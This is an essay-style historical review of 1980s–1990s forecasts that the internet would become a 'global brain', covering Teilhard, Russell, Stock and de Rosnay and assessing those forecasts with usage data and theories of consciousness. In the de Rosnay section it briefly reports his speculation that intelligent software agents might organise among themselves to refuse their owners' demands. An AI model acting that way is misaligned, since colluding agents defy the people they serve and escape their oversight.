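# Forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s that the internet would become a superhuman global brain, and what happened

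## What was forecast and how it can be scored

In the 1980s and 1990s some scientists, engineers and futurists forecast that computer networks, together with the people using them, would become a single intelligence greater than any human's, usually called the *global brain*. In the simplest version, people act as nerve cells and the network as the fibres between them, so that enough people in close enough contact would begin to think as one. *The Global Brain FAQ* lists planetary brain, world brain, global mind, noosphere, social brain and super-brain as rough equivalents.

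By the early 1990s the idea was circulating widely. The best place to see this is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which holds more than 4,200 statements about the future of networks, made by some 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with the help of 65 undergraduates. One entry is an October 1993 interview with Harley Hahn, who wrote popular books about the internet. Hahn guessed that in fifty years people would see the notion of the Net as a "collective consciousness" as a fair but naive start. He had evidently heard the notion many times, and he doubted that the Net was a collective consciousness at all.

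In 1994 Tom Gentry, a professor with a background in neuroscience at Stanislaus State University in California, told the local *Modesto Bee* that a user of the Net starts to feel like a cell in a "growing global brain". He expected a global memory and a global ethic to follow. In the passage Elon University quotes, the reporter said the theory was popular in computer and sociological journals. Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired*, went further the same year in his book *Out of Control*. He wrote that a global mind emerges from the union of telephones, computers and human brains, with an invisible hand of its own. In the extract at Elon University, he added that people would not know what it was thinking, because a mind's design keeps its parts from understanding the whole.

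These entries show that the idea had reached local newspapers as well as books about technology. But they aren't evidence of how many informed people believed it, because Anderson and her students collected predictions without polling anyone.

### Older versions of the idea

The idea of a global brain is much older than the internet. In *World Brain* (1938), a collection of lectures and essays, the English novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia. A large editorial organisation would run it and continually revise it, and students anywhere could consult the source documents on microfilm. Wells called it a planetary memory and hoped that shared knowledge would end human conflict. It was a brain only in the sense of a store of knowledge that everybody could use. Arthur C. Clarke later treated the store of knowledge and the thinking machine as separate developments. In *Profiles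 of the Future* (1962), he expected a World Library in the developed countries by 2000 and a superintelligent machine that would absorb the library by 2100.

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Francis Heylighen sorts the tradition into three approaches. He is a cyberneticist (cybernetics is the study of communication and control in complex systems) and was one of the forecasters of the 1990s, so he criticizes the idea as someone who wanted it to work.

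*Organicism* treats society as a living body. Its great exponent, the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, pointed out that societies, like animals, grow, become more complex and develop parts that cannot do without each other. Although he based his sociology on this comparison, he stopped short of a social mind, because consciousness in a higher animal sits in one small part of the body, while in a society it is spread through all the members. This is a serious objection to any talk of a global mind. Heylighen objects to organicism for a different reason, which is that organicists overlook conflict and competition and so tend to defend things as they are.

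*Encyclopedism* is the attempt to build a universal store of knowledge. Its proponents include Wells, the French Encyclopedists of the eighteenth century and the Belgian Paul Otlet, who in 1935 imagined a person in an armchair calling up any passage of any document on a screen. Heylighen thinks this approach relies too much on planning and takes too little account of how hard it is to unify knowledge that keeps changing and depends on context. He regards Wikipedia, which had over 3 million articles in English by 2010, as close to what Wells and Otlet wanted but still far from an active, autonomous brain.

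*Emergentism* is the belief that a higher level of consciousness will emerge from the connections themselves. Emergence means that a whole behaves in ways that none of its parts does alone. The best-known emergentist is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, whose noosphere was a layer of human thought around the Earth. Heylighen criticises this group most harshly. He suspects them of wishful thinking because they assume that more communication will bring about a global brain but never explain how or why.

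### The size of the internet, then and now

The *internet* is the worldwide network of computer networks. The *web* is the system of linked pages that runs on it, alongside other services such as email and file transfer. Tim Berners-Lee, a British scientist, laid the web's foundation in 1991 by combining a simple format for linked documents with a universal scheme of addresses for finding them. People now use the two words interchangeably, which makes the early forecasts hard to understand. According to *Web Growth Summary* (Gray, 1996), the web accounted for 0.5% of the traffic on NSFNET, then the internet's main trunk line, in June 1993, while file transfer accounted for 42.9%. By March 1995 the web's share had reached 23.9%, about level with file transfer. Someone who wrote about "the Net" in 1993 therefore mostly meant files, messages and discussion groups.

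Early statistics count machines because nobody had a register of users. Lottor (1992), in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, took the oldest numbers from the official table in which network administrators registered their computers. For later years he used a program that searched the internet's directories of names and collected the *hosts* listed there. A host is roughly a computer with a name and an address on the network. He regarded his totals as a minimum. In January 1992, for example, the program failed to get the lists for about 800 of 17,000 domains. Zakon (1997) continued the series in *Hobbes' Internet Timeline*. The count ended in January 2019 with the last edition of Internet Systems Consortium's *Internet Domain Survey*, and Statista's *Number of worldwide internet hosts in the domain name system (DNS)* (2019) gives the final figure.

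The standard estimates of how many people are online come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The news reports *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (IT-Online, 2026) and *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (ABC Color, 2026) give its latest figures.

| Date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 1982 | 235 hosts | Lottor |
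| January 1993 | 1,313,000 hosts | Zakon |
| June 1993 | 130 web sites | Gray |
| January 1996 | 9,472,000 hosts | Zakon |
| January 1996 | 100,000 web sites | Gray |
| 2005 | just over 1 billion users, 15% of the world's population | ABC Color |
| January 2019 | about 1.01 billion hosts | Statista |
| 2026 | 6.3 billion users, 76% of the world's population | IT-Online |

Hosts and users are different measures, so the table's last rows do not continue the first ones. The table still indicates how little evidence the forecasters had. Peter Russell, a British writer trained in physics, coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982, when the official host table listed 235 machines. Kelly and Gentry spoke in a year when the number of web sites rose from 623 to about 10,000. In the second half of 1993 that number had been doubling in under three months, which made even extreme forecasts understandable.

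### Four claims and four verdicts

A forecast of a global brain usually contains several claims, and some can come true without the others, so it helps to score each one separately.

The *connection claim* is that the network will link most people and most recorded knowledge. It is the easiest claim to check, at least for people. The ITU estimates that the share of people online passed a quarter in 2009 and a half in 2019, so forecasts that most people would be connected have been right since 2019. Forecasts that everyone would be connected have not come true, because 2 billion people are still offline. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries.

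The *performance claim* is that the network as a whole will solve problems that no person or ordinary organisation can. Checking it requires a problem and something to compare the network with. Wikipedia is a reasonable candidate, since its volunteers have written the largest encyclopedia ever made. But success at one kind of task falls far short of general superhuman intelligence, and a forecaster who claims the latter has to say how wide a range of problems would count.

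The *single-mind claim* is that the whole will be one agent, with goals or experience of its own. It is much stronger than the performance claim. The members of a scientific discipline collectively know things that no single member knows, but nobody supposes that the discipline wants or feels anything. Spencer's objection applies to the single-mind claim but not to the performance claim.

The final part of a forecast is the *route claim*, which is about how the outcome would come about. Some authors relied on growth alone, while others thought that the links would have to learn from use. A route claim can be wrong even if the outcome occurs, because it may occur in a different way. Heylighen argues generally against the easy routes. Evolution has sometimes joined selfish units into a larger whole, as when single cells formed multicellular organisms, but it has done so rarely, because a cooperative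 group needs some way to control free riders, the members who take the benefits and contribute nothing. More cable does not obviously provide that control. Heylighen thinks shared culture can, since a majority in close communication presses a lone cheat to conform, and he expects global communication to spread such cultures more widely.

Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A claim is *met* if what the author described has happened, by the author's date if there is one. It is *partly met* if a definite part of it has happened, or all of it but late. It is *not met* if the date has passed without the event, or if the author gave no date and nothing of the kind had happened by late 2026. It is *not testable* if the author named no observation that would count against it. Some dates are still in the future (the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, for instance, allowed until 2030 for a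 superhuman intelligence), so the verdicts on those claims, like those on undated ones, apply only as of late 2026.

The last verdict applies to a claim's wording and leaves open whether the claim is true. Kelly's global mind is the clearest case. In two passages reproduced by Elon University, he held that its thoughts and actions would be beyond human understanding and that the search for the place where its "I am" hides would never end. On his terms, a world with a global mind would look the same to the people in it as a world without one, because nobody would find the mind in either.

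Forecasts are much easier to score when they include a date. Elon University and the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked experts several times between 2005 and 2011 what digital life would be like in 2020. Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) then compared eight trends from the answers with what had happened. This was possible because all the experts had answered a question about the same year. The remarks of the early 1990s are looser, and a single sentence often contains one dated claim and one undated one.

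### A worked example: Huitema in 1995

Christian Huitema was a researcher at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, and a trustee of the Internet Society. On 1 November 1995 the periodical *Tech Europe*, in an article about a telecommunications forum in Geneva, reported two predictions of his. By 2020 the internet would connect 12 billion machines, from "cardiac simulators" to the brakes of cars. And the network could allow a million human brains to join up into a sort of planetary superbrain. Elon University marks the entry as a paraphrase, so the words belong to the reporter and it would be unfair to lean on them too heavily. ("Simulators" is presumably a slip for stimulators, that is, pacemakers.)

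Huitema's forecast of 12 billion machines is a connection claim with a number and a year. The Internet Systems Consortium's survey counted about 1.01 billion hosts in January 2019, less than a tenth of what Huitema expected. That count is only a minimum for the number of connected machines, because a household or a hospital can run dozens of devices behind one public address. If each host were one machine, the verdict would be "not met" by a wide margin. The survey also covered only the older type of address, IPv4. The consortium's *ISC terminates long-running IPv4 Domain Survey, looks towards IPv6* explains that growth had moved to the newer type and to private networks, and the consortium ended the survey because it had become misleading.

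The number of users is better evidence. ITU's *Statistics* puts the share of people online at 60% in 2020 and estimates that 1.3 billion more joined by 2025, for a total of about 6 billion. That implies about 4.7 billion users in 2020. Twelve billion machines would be about two and a half per user, including servers, cars, cameras and electricity meters that belong to no particular user. Many people would come close to that average with just a phone and a computer. "Met" therefore seems the more likely verdict, but it is inferred from the number of users, and only a count of devices could confirm it.

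The superbrain forecast is harder to score. According to *Tech Europe*, Huitema said that a superbrain *could* form, but he gave no year for it and no task that it would perform. The only number in the forecast, a million brains, does not help. Zakon lists 6,642,000 hosts for July 1995, four months before the article, so a million people were very probably already in contact over the network. Huitema clearly meant something still to come, so contact among a million people could not be enough, and the article does not specify what else has to happen.

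The superbrain forecast has to be scored "not testable" because Huitema did not specify a test, and the result could depend on which one a reader chose. One reader might ask whether a million people working together over the network could design a vaccine that no company or university had managed to design. That would be a fair test of the performance claim, but Huitema never agreed to it. Another reader might choose the writing of an encyclopedia, a test the forecast would pass.

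## Teilhard de Chardin and Peter Russell: a planetary mind from ten billion people

The belief that a planetary mind will form once enough people are in close enough contact comes mainly from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He wrote his principal book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, in the 1930s, before computer networks existed, but his Jesuit superiors forbade him to publish it. It came out in 1955, after his death, and in English translation in 1959. Peter Russell turned the idea into an argument about numbers in 1982, when computer networks were still very small.

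### Teilhard's argument

Teilhard held that everything in the universe has an inner, mental side as well as the outer side that science measures. He thought the inner side was too faint to notice in a stone but grew stronger as matter became more complex, from atoms to molecules, cells, animals and human beings. He reasoned that because minds evolved gradually, even the simplest matter must have some rudiment of mind. To explain the growth, he divided energy into "tangential" energy, which is what physicists mean by the word, and "radial" energy, which is psychic and increases with complexity.

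Even the biologist Julian Huxley, a strong sympathiser who introduced the English edition of Teilhard's book, suggested that complexity of a certain sort might be necessary for a mind without causing one. The forecast needs complexity to cause consciousness, so that a more complex humanity has to become more conscious. If a mind merely requires complexity, humanity could grow more complex for ever without a new mind appearing.

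Humans covered the planet and remained one species, while other successful animal groups split into many as they spread. Huxley mentions about 8,500 species of birds and over half a million of insects. Teilhard attributed human unity to reflection, the ability to know that one knows, which lets people communicate and combine with others far outside their families, whereas a hive or an ant-hill unites only the offspring of a single mother.

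Teilhard next argues that because the Earth is round, growing populations could not keep moving apart as they could have on an endless plain, and from the Neolithic age onwards they had to pack in more tightly. Minds in close contact stimulate one another. Railways, cars and aeroplanes extended each person's reach from a few miles to hundreds, and radio made everyone present "in every corner of the earth" at once. Each extension of one person's reach adds to the pressure on everyone else, so the process reinforces itself.

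Teilhard equated evolution with the rise of consciousness, and the rise of consciousness with union. He thought a united humanity could take two forms. The simpler was science, a shared power of knowing and acting. The deeper was what he called unanimity, in which the noosphere becomes a closed system where each person "sees, feels, desires and suffers" the same things as everyone else at the same time. He described the result as a sort of super-consciousness.

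Teilhard called the end point of this process *Omega*. He argued that a supreme consciousness must have the best feature of ours, a centre or "I", so the universe must converge on something like a person. Cells in a body and members of a society become more specialised when they join, and he thought that people joined in Omega would likewise become more distinct and more themselves, rather than dissolving in a great All like salt in water. He believed that only love could join them in this way, because it unites people at the centre of what they are. He also held that Omega was already present and drawing people on, and by this stage his argument is largely theology.

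Teilhard acknowledged that peoples forced up against one another had become hostile, and that mass organisation had produced Communism and National Socialism, "the ant-hill instead of brotherhood". He argued that totalitarianism distorted something magnificent, like a good machine running in reverse, and that two centuries were far too short a test when modern humans had taken half a million years to develop from their forerunners. These two arguments meant that no amount of war or hatred could count against his theory.

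Teilhard acknowledged that there was no tangible evidence for either absolute optimism or absolute pessimism about the future of mind. He chose optimism because he thought the mind could not go on thinking without it, and he added that the best guarantee of a thing's happening is that it "appears to us as vitally necessary". This is a very poor guarantee, because needing something doesn't make it happen.

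### The noosphere as a thinking machine

Teilhard gave machines a larger part in *The Formation of the Noosphere*, an essay published in January 1947 that describes the noosphere as an anatomist would describe a body. Its heredity is education, through which schools, libraries and museums pass on what chromosomes cannot. Its limbs are tools, which no longer belong to single users because every new machine depends on all the existing ones. Together they form "a single gigantic network girdling the earth". Its brain consists of hundreds of millions of people thinking collectively, linked by radio and television, with electronic computers to speed up their research.

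Teilhard saw a function even in unemployment. Machines were putting tens of millions of people out of work, and economists wanted to find them new jobs, which he thought would be a biological absurdity. He thought industry was freeing people for research, just as automatic digestion frees the brain for thought, and he expected research to become humanity's main business.

He also noticed a serious difficulty in the comparison with a brain, since each unit of the collective brain is a thinking person and nerve fibres do not think. He conceded that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared that stood to people as the "I" stands to brain cells. But he did claim that in his own time, minds working together were reaching results that no member could reach alone. His examples were the ideas of the atom and evolution, which nobody could have developed or exhausted single-handed.

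That is a modest form of the performance claim. It was already true in 1947, so the later growth of the internet could not confirm it. More boldly, Teilhard expected the two great power blocs of his day to merge and mankind to wake up in a "pan-organized" world. People are much more closely connected now, but the forecast of a single world organisation is "not met". Teilhard also thought humanity would be complete only when it had a psychic centre of its own. He allowed several million years for that, so the single-mind claim is "not testable" on any human timescale.

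### Medawar and other critics

Bernard Towers noted in *Teilhard de Chardin* that several critics named the English translation book of the year and that one contributor to the *Sunday Times* thought it possibly the book of the century. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi complained in a 1960 review that people with diametrically opposed views could read the book with equal enthusiasm. He thought such an ambiguous text had avoided the decisive issues. Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023) reproduces part of the review.

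The most famous attack on *The Phenomenon of Man* was a review of the same title, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1961 by Peter Medawar, a British biologist who had just won a Nobel Prize for his work on the immune system. Medawar called most of the book nonsense and excused Teilhard of dishonesty only on the ground that he had first taken great pains to deceive himself. Much of the review ridicules Teilhard's prose. That proves nothing about the noosphere, but Medawar also made several substantive objections.

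One objection is to Teilhard's use of words. He asked people to read the book purely as a scientific treatise, yet he used *energy*, *tension*, *force* and *dimension* as metaphors while relying on their authority in physics. He described consciousness variously as a form of energy, a dimension and a thing made of particles. He also wrote that complexity increases "in geometrical progression" up the scale of animals, which requires a quantity that can be multiplied, but he never supplied one. He described even the first cells as infinitely complex, which, as Medawar remarked, seems to leave little room for improvement.

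Teilhard also claimed that the growth of nervous systems proves evolution has a main line leading to mankind. Medawar objected that Teilhard had obtained this line by setting aside the cases that don't fit, such as plants, which have no nervous system, and insects, which Teilhard treated evasively. Evolution does often produce more integrated organisms, but no scientific evidence supports a main line. This badly damages the forecast, because without such a line, the past growth of primate brains gives no reason to expect a further stage.

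Medawar did offer Teilhard one charitable translation. A fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium, so "radial energy" might mean something like *information* in the engineers' sense. To go on and identify information with consciousness, however, struck Medawar as a silly metaphysical conceit. (Some neuroscientists now defend a relative of that idea, and it has consequences for the internet, which come up below.)

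Medawar thought so many readers found the book convincing because they were gullible and had a taste for obscurity. The French biologist Jacques Monod, quoted in IIT Kanpur's *The Phenomenon of Man*, thought that people would like to believe themselves necessary, "ordained from all eternity". Heylighen later made a similar charge of wishful thinking, and Teilhard's own remark about vital necessity supports both Monod and Heylighen.

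### The prophet of the net

By the 1990s few biologists took Teilhard seriously, but writers on technology did. In June 1995 *Wired* magazine published Jennifer Cobb Kreisberg's article "A Globe, Clothing Itself with a Brain", whose title comes from one of his phrases. Kreisberg presented him as an obscure priest who had foreseen the Net half a century before it arrived, and she read the noosphere as a description of the electronic membrane spreading over the planet. Later writers took up this reading. A Science Musings essay (2002) applied his sentence about radio waves to mobile phones and wireless internet access, and Vidal (2021), in a commentary on the 1947 essay, treats "global brain" and "noosphere" as almost synonymous.

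Teilhard foresaw that machines would form one worldwide system and that communication and computing would both matter to collective thought. But the radio and television he wrote about already existed, and he listed computers separately, as fast calculators for researchers. He described neither computers exchanging messages nor documents linked to one another. Paul Otlet had come much closer to describing the web in 1935.

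Kreisberg's article also left Teilhard's argument as weak as it had been in 1961. Teilhard had already assumed that communications would improve. He had not explained how better communications would produce a single mind, and the arrival of the web did not provide an explanation.

### Russell's ten billion

Peter Russell tried to be more definite. He was interested in Eastern religion and had already written a book on transcendental meditation. His book on the global brain came out in Britain in 1982 as *The Awakening Earth* and in the United States the next year as *The Global Brain*. According to Heylighen, Russell began with James Grier Miller's living systems theory, which lists functions that any living thing must perform, such as processing resources, learning and making decisions. Russell matched these functions to parts of world society, concluded that it resembled an organism, and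 then asked when it might develop a mind.

He answered by comparing atoms, nerve cells and people. It takes about ten billion atoms to make a simple living cell, and about ten billion nerve cells in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, to make a mind that can reflect on itself. The world's population was then about 4.6 billion and rising toward ten billion. If a new kind of whole emerges at roughly ten billion parts, then ten billion people, properly connected, might form something as far beyond a person as a person is beyond a cell.

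Russell thought a global brain would require cooperation as well as numbers, and he put much of his hope in meditation and other techniques for raising consciousness. In her *Foreword* to a later edition, Marilyn Ferguson, who edited a newsletter on brain research, cited reports that people's brain waves synchronized when they "tuned in" to each other as evidence of a hidden link among living things. She also repeated Russell's concern that the global brain should turn out sane, and advised individuals, as its neurons, to save resources and elect good leaders.

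Russell's book of the early 1980s made one forecast with a date, that the world's telecommunications network could equal a whole brain in complexity by 2000. He estimated that the network of the mid-1970s was no more complex than a pea-sized piece of brain, but data-processing capacity was doubling every two and a half years. The arithmetic roughly works, since twenty-five years give ten doublings, a factor of about a thousand, and a brain has the volume of a few thousand peas.

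Whether Russell's forecast came true depends on what "complexity" means. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López calculated in *Science* in 2011 that all the world's general-purpose computers together could carry out 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> instructions a second in 2007, and that this capacity had been growing by 58% a year. That implies nearly 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> in 2000, a little above their figure of 10<sup>17</sup> for the most nerve impulses that one brain can fire in a second. Russell was therefore about right on processing capacity, but far off on connections. A human brain has something like 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the junctions between its nerve cells, so the billion people online in 2005 would each have needed 100,000 working links to match it. The forecast was partly met, though no sign of a mind appeared when the world's computers drew level with a brain in raw capacity around 2000.

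Russell later rewrote the chapter for the age of the web as *Towards a Global Brain*. He now based his argument on an analogy with an embryo's brain, which first multiplies its cells and then wires them together. Population growth is slowing while communication spreads, so humanity seemed to him to have entered the wiring stage. He compared links between pages to the associations of memory, and expected search engines and small search programs to lead to a web that would form new associations and solve problems, "a system that can learn and think for itself". This claim about how a global brain would develop is quite different from the one about ten billion parts, and he gave no date for it.

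### Why the count does not predict a mind

Russell's figures can be checked, and some are more accurate than others. A bacterium such as *E. coli* has a volume of about a cubic micrometre and is mostly water, so it contains about 10<sup>11</sup> atoms. The best counts of brain cells come from dissolving the tissue and counting the cell nuclei. Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used this method on human brains in 2009, and Herculano-Houzel's group used it on an African elephant's brain in 2014. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated the whale's total in 2014 by sampling its cortex under a microscope. The figures for people are based on the ITU's estimates.

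| Whole | Parts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacterium | atoms | 100 billion |
| Typical human cell | atoms | 100 trillion |
| Human cortex | neurons | 16 billion |
| Human cerebellum | neurons | 69 billion |
| Whole human brain | neurons | 86 billion |
| Elephant cortex | neurons | 5.6 billion |
| Whole elephant brain | neurons | 257 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale cortex | neurons | 37 billion |
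| Humanity, 2026 | people | 8.3 billion |
| Internet users, 2026 | people | 6.3 billion |

Heylighen dismissed the comparison partly because the brain has about 100 billion neurons, ten times Russell's number. But Russell was counting the cortex, and its 16 billion neurons are close enough to ten billion for an argument about orders of magnitude. He got the match only by choosing the cortex, however, and the number of neurons is a bad guide to whether a brain is conscious. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has four times as many neurons as the cortex, yet a few people born without one are plainly conscious, though they have difficulty with movement and speech.

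Comparing species leads to the same conclusion. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Even if only the cortex is counted, a pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons as a person. Ten billion is not a minimum either. A mouse has only about 14 million neurons in its cortex, and most scientists who study the subject think that mice feel pain. At the lower level, the number of atoms in a living cell ranges from a few billion in the smallest bacteria to 100 trillion or more in an ordinary human cell. Ten billion falls within this range, but so do many other numbers.

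A simpler objection is that the life or consciousness Russell wanted to explain can disappear while the number of parts stays the same. A bacterium that died a second ago has as many atoms as it had when alive, and a patient under general anaesthetic has as many neurons as when awake. The difference must lie in how the parts interact.

In his introduction to Teilhard's book, Huxley had already described a mind as something that belongs to organisms able to take in many kinds of information, combine it, and use it to direct what they do next. Those abilities depend on organisation. By this test, humanity would have a mind if the world as a whole took in information and acted on it as a unit. It does so occasionally and badly, and this would be much the same with six billion people as with ten billion.

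If the ten-billion threshold were real, the world would be close to it. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Gottfried Mayer-Kress, a German complexity theorist, later added a second condition, that communication must reach a certain speed and intensity.

### Could the whole be conscious?

Integrated information theory gives the most definite answer to whether a linked humanity could have experiences of its own. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, proposed it in 2004 and has since developed it with Christof Koch and others. They identify consciousness with integrated information, written Φ (phi). To find a system's Φ, one works out how its present state constrains its past and future states, then divides the system where doing so makes the least difference and measures how much of that constraint is lost. If nothing is lost, Φ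 is zero and the system as a whole has no experience. The theory is related to the idea that Medawar found silly, although Φ measures causes and effects within a system, which is different from information in the engineers' sense.

The theory's most important rule for a global brain is that where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Tononi and Koch applied this rule to groups in "Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?" (2015). Two people in conversation exchange far less information than passes between the halves of either brain, across some 200 million nerve fibres. Φ therefore peaks in each brain, and the pair has no experience of its own. Adding six billion more people who exchange posts and messages does not change this.

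The rule also implies that if links between brains ever became so rich that the whole had a higher Φ than any single brain, the whole would be conscious and the individual minds would cease to exist. Teilhard, by contrast, expected people in Omega to become more distinct.

Tononi and Koch argue that conventional computers, considered without the people who use them, also have very little Φ whatever program they run, because each circuit element affects only a few others at a time. In 2012, however, Koch had speculated that it might already feel like something to be the internet.

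The theory is a weak basis for any verdict. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large, regular grid of very simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted the result but denied it was absurd. In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, and *Nature Neuroscience* published a fuller version of the complaint in March 2025, along with a reply from the theory's defenders. A month later the Cogitate Consortium reported in *Nature* on an experiment designed jointly by supporters of this theory and of its main rival. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at images, and the results went against important predictions of both theories. The team did not find the sustained synchrony that integrated information theory predicts at the back of the cortex.

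The rival is global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. A worldwide news event looks a little like such a broadcast, but a workspace has to be narrow enough that only one item at a time is selected to guide the whole system, and the internet carries billions of unrelated exchanges simultaneously.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes the best argument on the other side in "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015). He asks materialists, who think that minds are wholly physical, to imagine intelligent aliens with peculiar bodies. One species has its brain spread over detachable limbs that signal to one another with light. In another, millions of insects inside the head act as neurons. He argues that if these beings talked, traded and grieved as people do, it would be prejudice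 to deny that they had experiences because their brains were scattered or made of insects.

He then points out that the United States has most of the features that persuaded us the aliens were conscious. Its parts exchange enormous amounts of information. It monitors itself, defends its borders, pursues goals and responds to threats. Materialists who grant consciousness to the aliens, and to rabbits, need a reason to deny it to the country. Schwitzgebel thinks materialists have to accept either that the country is conscious or some other strange conclusion, though he doesn't insist on the first.

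François Kammerer replied that there is a principled way to deny that the United States is conscious. The country behaves as it does because its citizens have thoughts about it, which lead them to vote, pay taxes and enlist. Neurons have no thoughts about the person they belong to. Kammerer proposed that a whole is not conscious when its organisation depends in this way on its parts' own conscious ideas of it. The proposal builds on the difference Teilhard had noticed between nerve fibres and people. Oddly, it also implies that an alien could lose its inner life if the insects in its head found out what they were doing.

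Christian List took a different view in 2018. He accepts that companies and states can be agents, with beliefs and goals that differ from those of their members, but he doubts that they feel anything, because their information is much less integrated than a brain's. The single-mind claim could refer to either goals or experience. A well-organised state may have goals of its own, but the internet has no procedure for settling on one, so it is a weaker candidate than a state.

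Neither Schwitzgebel's view nor that of his critics supports Russell's threshold of ten billion people. Some 300 million Americans were enough to form a mind if Schwitzgebel is right, and even ten billion people would not be enough if his critics are right. Russell never said what people would observe if the global mind woke up, apart from a change in how they saw themselves, so his single-mind claim is "not testable".

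Roger Nelson, a psychologist at Princeton, started the Global Consciousness Project in 1998 to look for a worldwide mind directly. It used a network of electronic random-number generators, eventually about 65 around the world, each producing 200 random bits a second. The hypothesis was that the outputs would become slightly less random when millions of people shared an emotion, for example at New Year or after a disaster. By 2015 the project had tested 500 events, and Nelson put the odds against getting the combined result by chance at more than a trillion to one. Critics have concentrated on how the team chose the events and the periods to analyse. Edwin May and James Spottiswoode, themselves parapsychologists, re-examined the data for 11 September 2001 and found that the reported effect depended on a lucky choice of time window. No one has proposed a mechanism by which shared emotion could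 alter an electronic circuit. Peter Bancel, a physicist who worked on the data for years, concluded in 2017 that they did not support a global consciousness. He thought the anomaly was real but fitted better with an influence from the experimenters who picked the events.

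## Gregory Stock and Joël de Rosnay: humanity and its machines as one organism

Gregory Stock, an American biologist, and Joël de Rosnay, a French scientist who had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held that people and their machines already formed one living thing and that computer networks were becoming its nervous system. The comparison of society with an organism was their main point, whereas Peter Russell used it as a first step towards his argument about numbers.

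### Metaman

In *Metaman*, Stock (1993) described human society as a *superorganism*, a group of organisms so dependent on one another that it behaves as a single organism, which he called Metaman. He meant this literally. He considered machines part of Metaman in the same way that a shell, though not alive, is part of the animal whose cells made it.

Stock argued that Metaman already thinks, because people and computers working together in science, government and business take in information, interpret it and act on it. He expected it to have a true "mind" once most of the world's stored information was electronic and as easy to rearrange as the patterns in a brain. He thought a sort of planetary consciousness might follow.

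Very few of these predictions have dates. In his review, *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, the roboticist Moravec agreed with most of Stock's book but called him timid about long-term predictions. Stock expected people to remember the twenty-first century for solar power, computer intelligence, space exploration and genetic engineering. That list has held up well, but all four were already under way in 1993, and all could succeed even if humanity is not an organism.

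Stock's most testable forecast was that war between major powers would probably never happen again. No such war has broken out since. But the last one ended in Korea in 1953, so the major powers had already been at peace with each other for forty years when Stock wrote, and fear of nuclear weapons explains that peace at least as well as interdependence does. Smaller wars have become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

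The Kirkus review of *Metaman* noted another of Stock's claims, that individual privacy must give way to the superorganism's need for data. Companies and governments now collect huge amounts of personal data, but for their own purposes, and often to compete with one another.

### The planetary brain and the cybiont

In *Le cerveau planétaire* ("The Planetary Brain"), de Rosnay (1986) thought that telecommunications were gradually joining human brains, the "neurons" of the Earth, into a brain the size of the globe that people were building from the inside. At the time, many French homes had a Minitel, a small terminal for looking things up over the telephone line.

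In *L'homme symbiotique* (1995), de Rosnay imagined the global brain as having a body, which he named the *cybiont*, from "cybernetics" and "biology". Resch (1999), in *Homo symbioticus*, a review of the German edition, reports that de Rosnay saw the internet as the embryo of the global brain and thought the organism was ill, with global warming as its fever and the hole in the ozone layer as its skin cancer. He blamed an economy in which everyone gains by using up nature for free. He wanted governments to put a price on ecological damage and to subtract used-up natural capital from national income. He also hoped for a "new humanism" based on solidarity, and expected the networks to encourage it by making people feel part of a wider community.

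In the interview *Une vision du futur* (Casalegno, 1998), de Rosnay placed the cybiont in the first or second half of the coming millennium and said the exact date mattered little. He called it a hypothetical model and a useful metaphor. He also said that it already existed in a primitive state, would not be born in a single step and would never be finished. No evidence could disprove a forecast this open-ended.

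His short-term forecasts, which were about tools and did not depend on a cybiont, were much more accurate. In the same interview he described "intelligent agents", programs that would sort their owner's email by priority, arrange meetings, follow a share portfolio and compare prices across hundreds of catalogues. Ordinary software was doing much of this within twenty years. He also warned that criminals might kidnap agents that held their owners' secrets, and that agents might organise among themselves to refuse demands. In *Pour une nouvelle culture de la societe informationnelle*, de Rosnay (1996) predicted "one-person multinationals" that could compete with established industrial firms.

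### The metasystem transition

Stock supported his claim by presenting Metaman as the fourth in a series of jumps in complexity, after those from chemicals to bacteria, from bacteria to more complex cells, and from those cells to animals. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist, set out the general theory behind this kind of argument in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). He used the term *metasystem transition* for the step at which many similar systems come under a new, higher level of control.

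The origin of animals shows how separate organisms can become one. A single-celled organism divides, and the daughter cells stay together instead of swimming off. Choanoflagellates, the closest living single-celled relatives of animals, still form colonies like this. At first the cells are much alike, and each could survive alone.

Next, chemical signals begin to control when each cell divides, moves or dies, and in most animals nerve cells later take over the fast part of this control. A lone cell just reacts to food, whereas an animal also regulates which of its cells react and how strongly. This regulation of the cells' own behaviour makes the animal a new level of organisation.

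Specialisation becomes useful once there is a system of control. A cell that stopped feeding itself would die alone, but in a coordinated body other cells feed it, so it can become muscle or nerve. Turchin added that the controlled units then increase in number and variety, because more units and more kinds of unit are useful when something can coordinate them. A human body has about 30 trillion cells of several hundred types.

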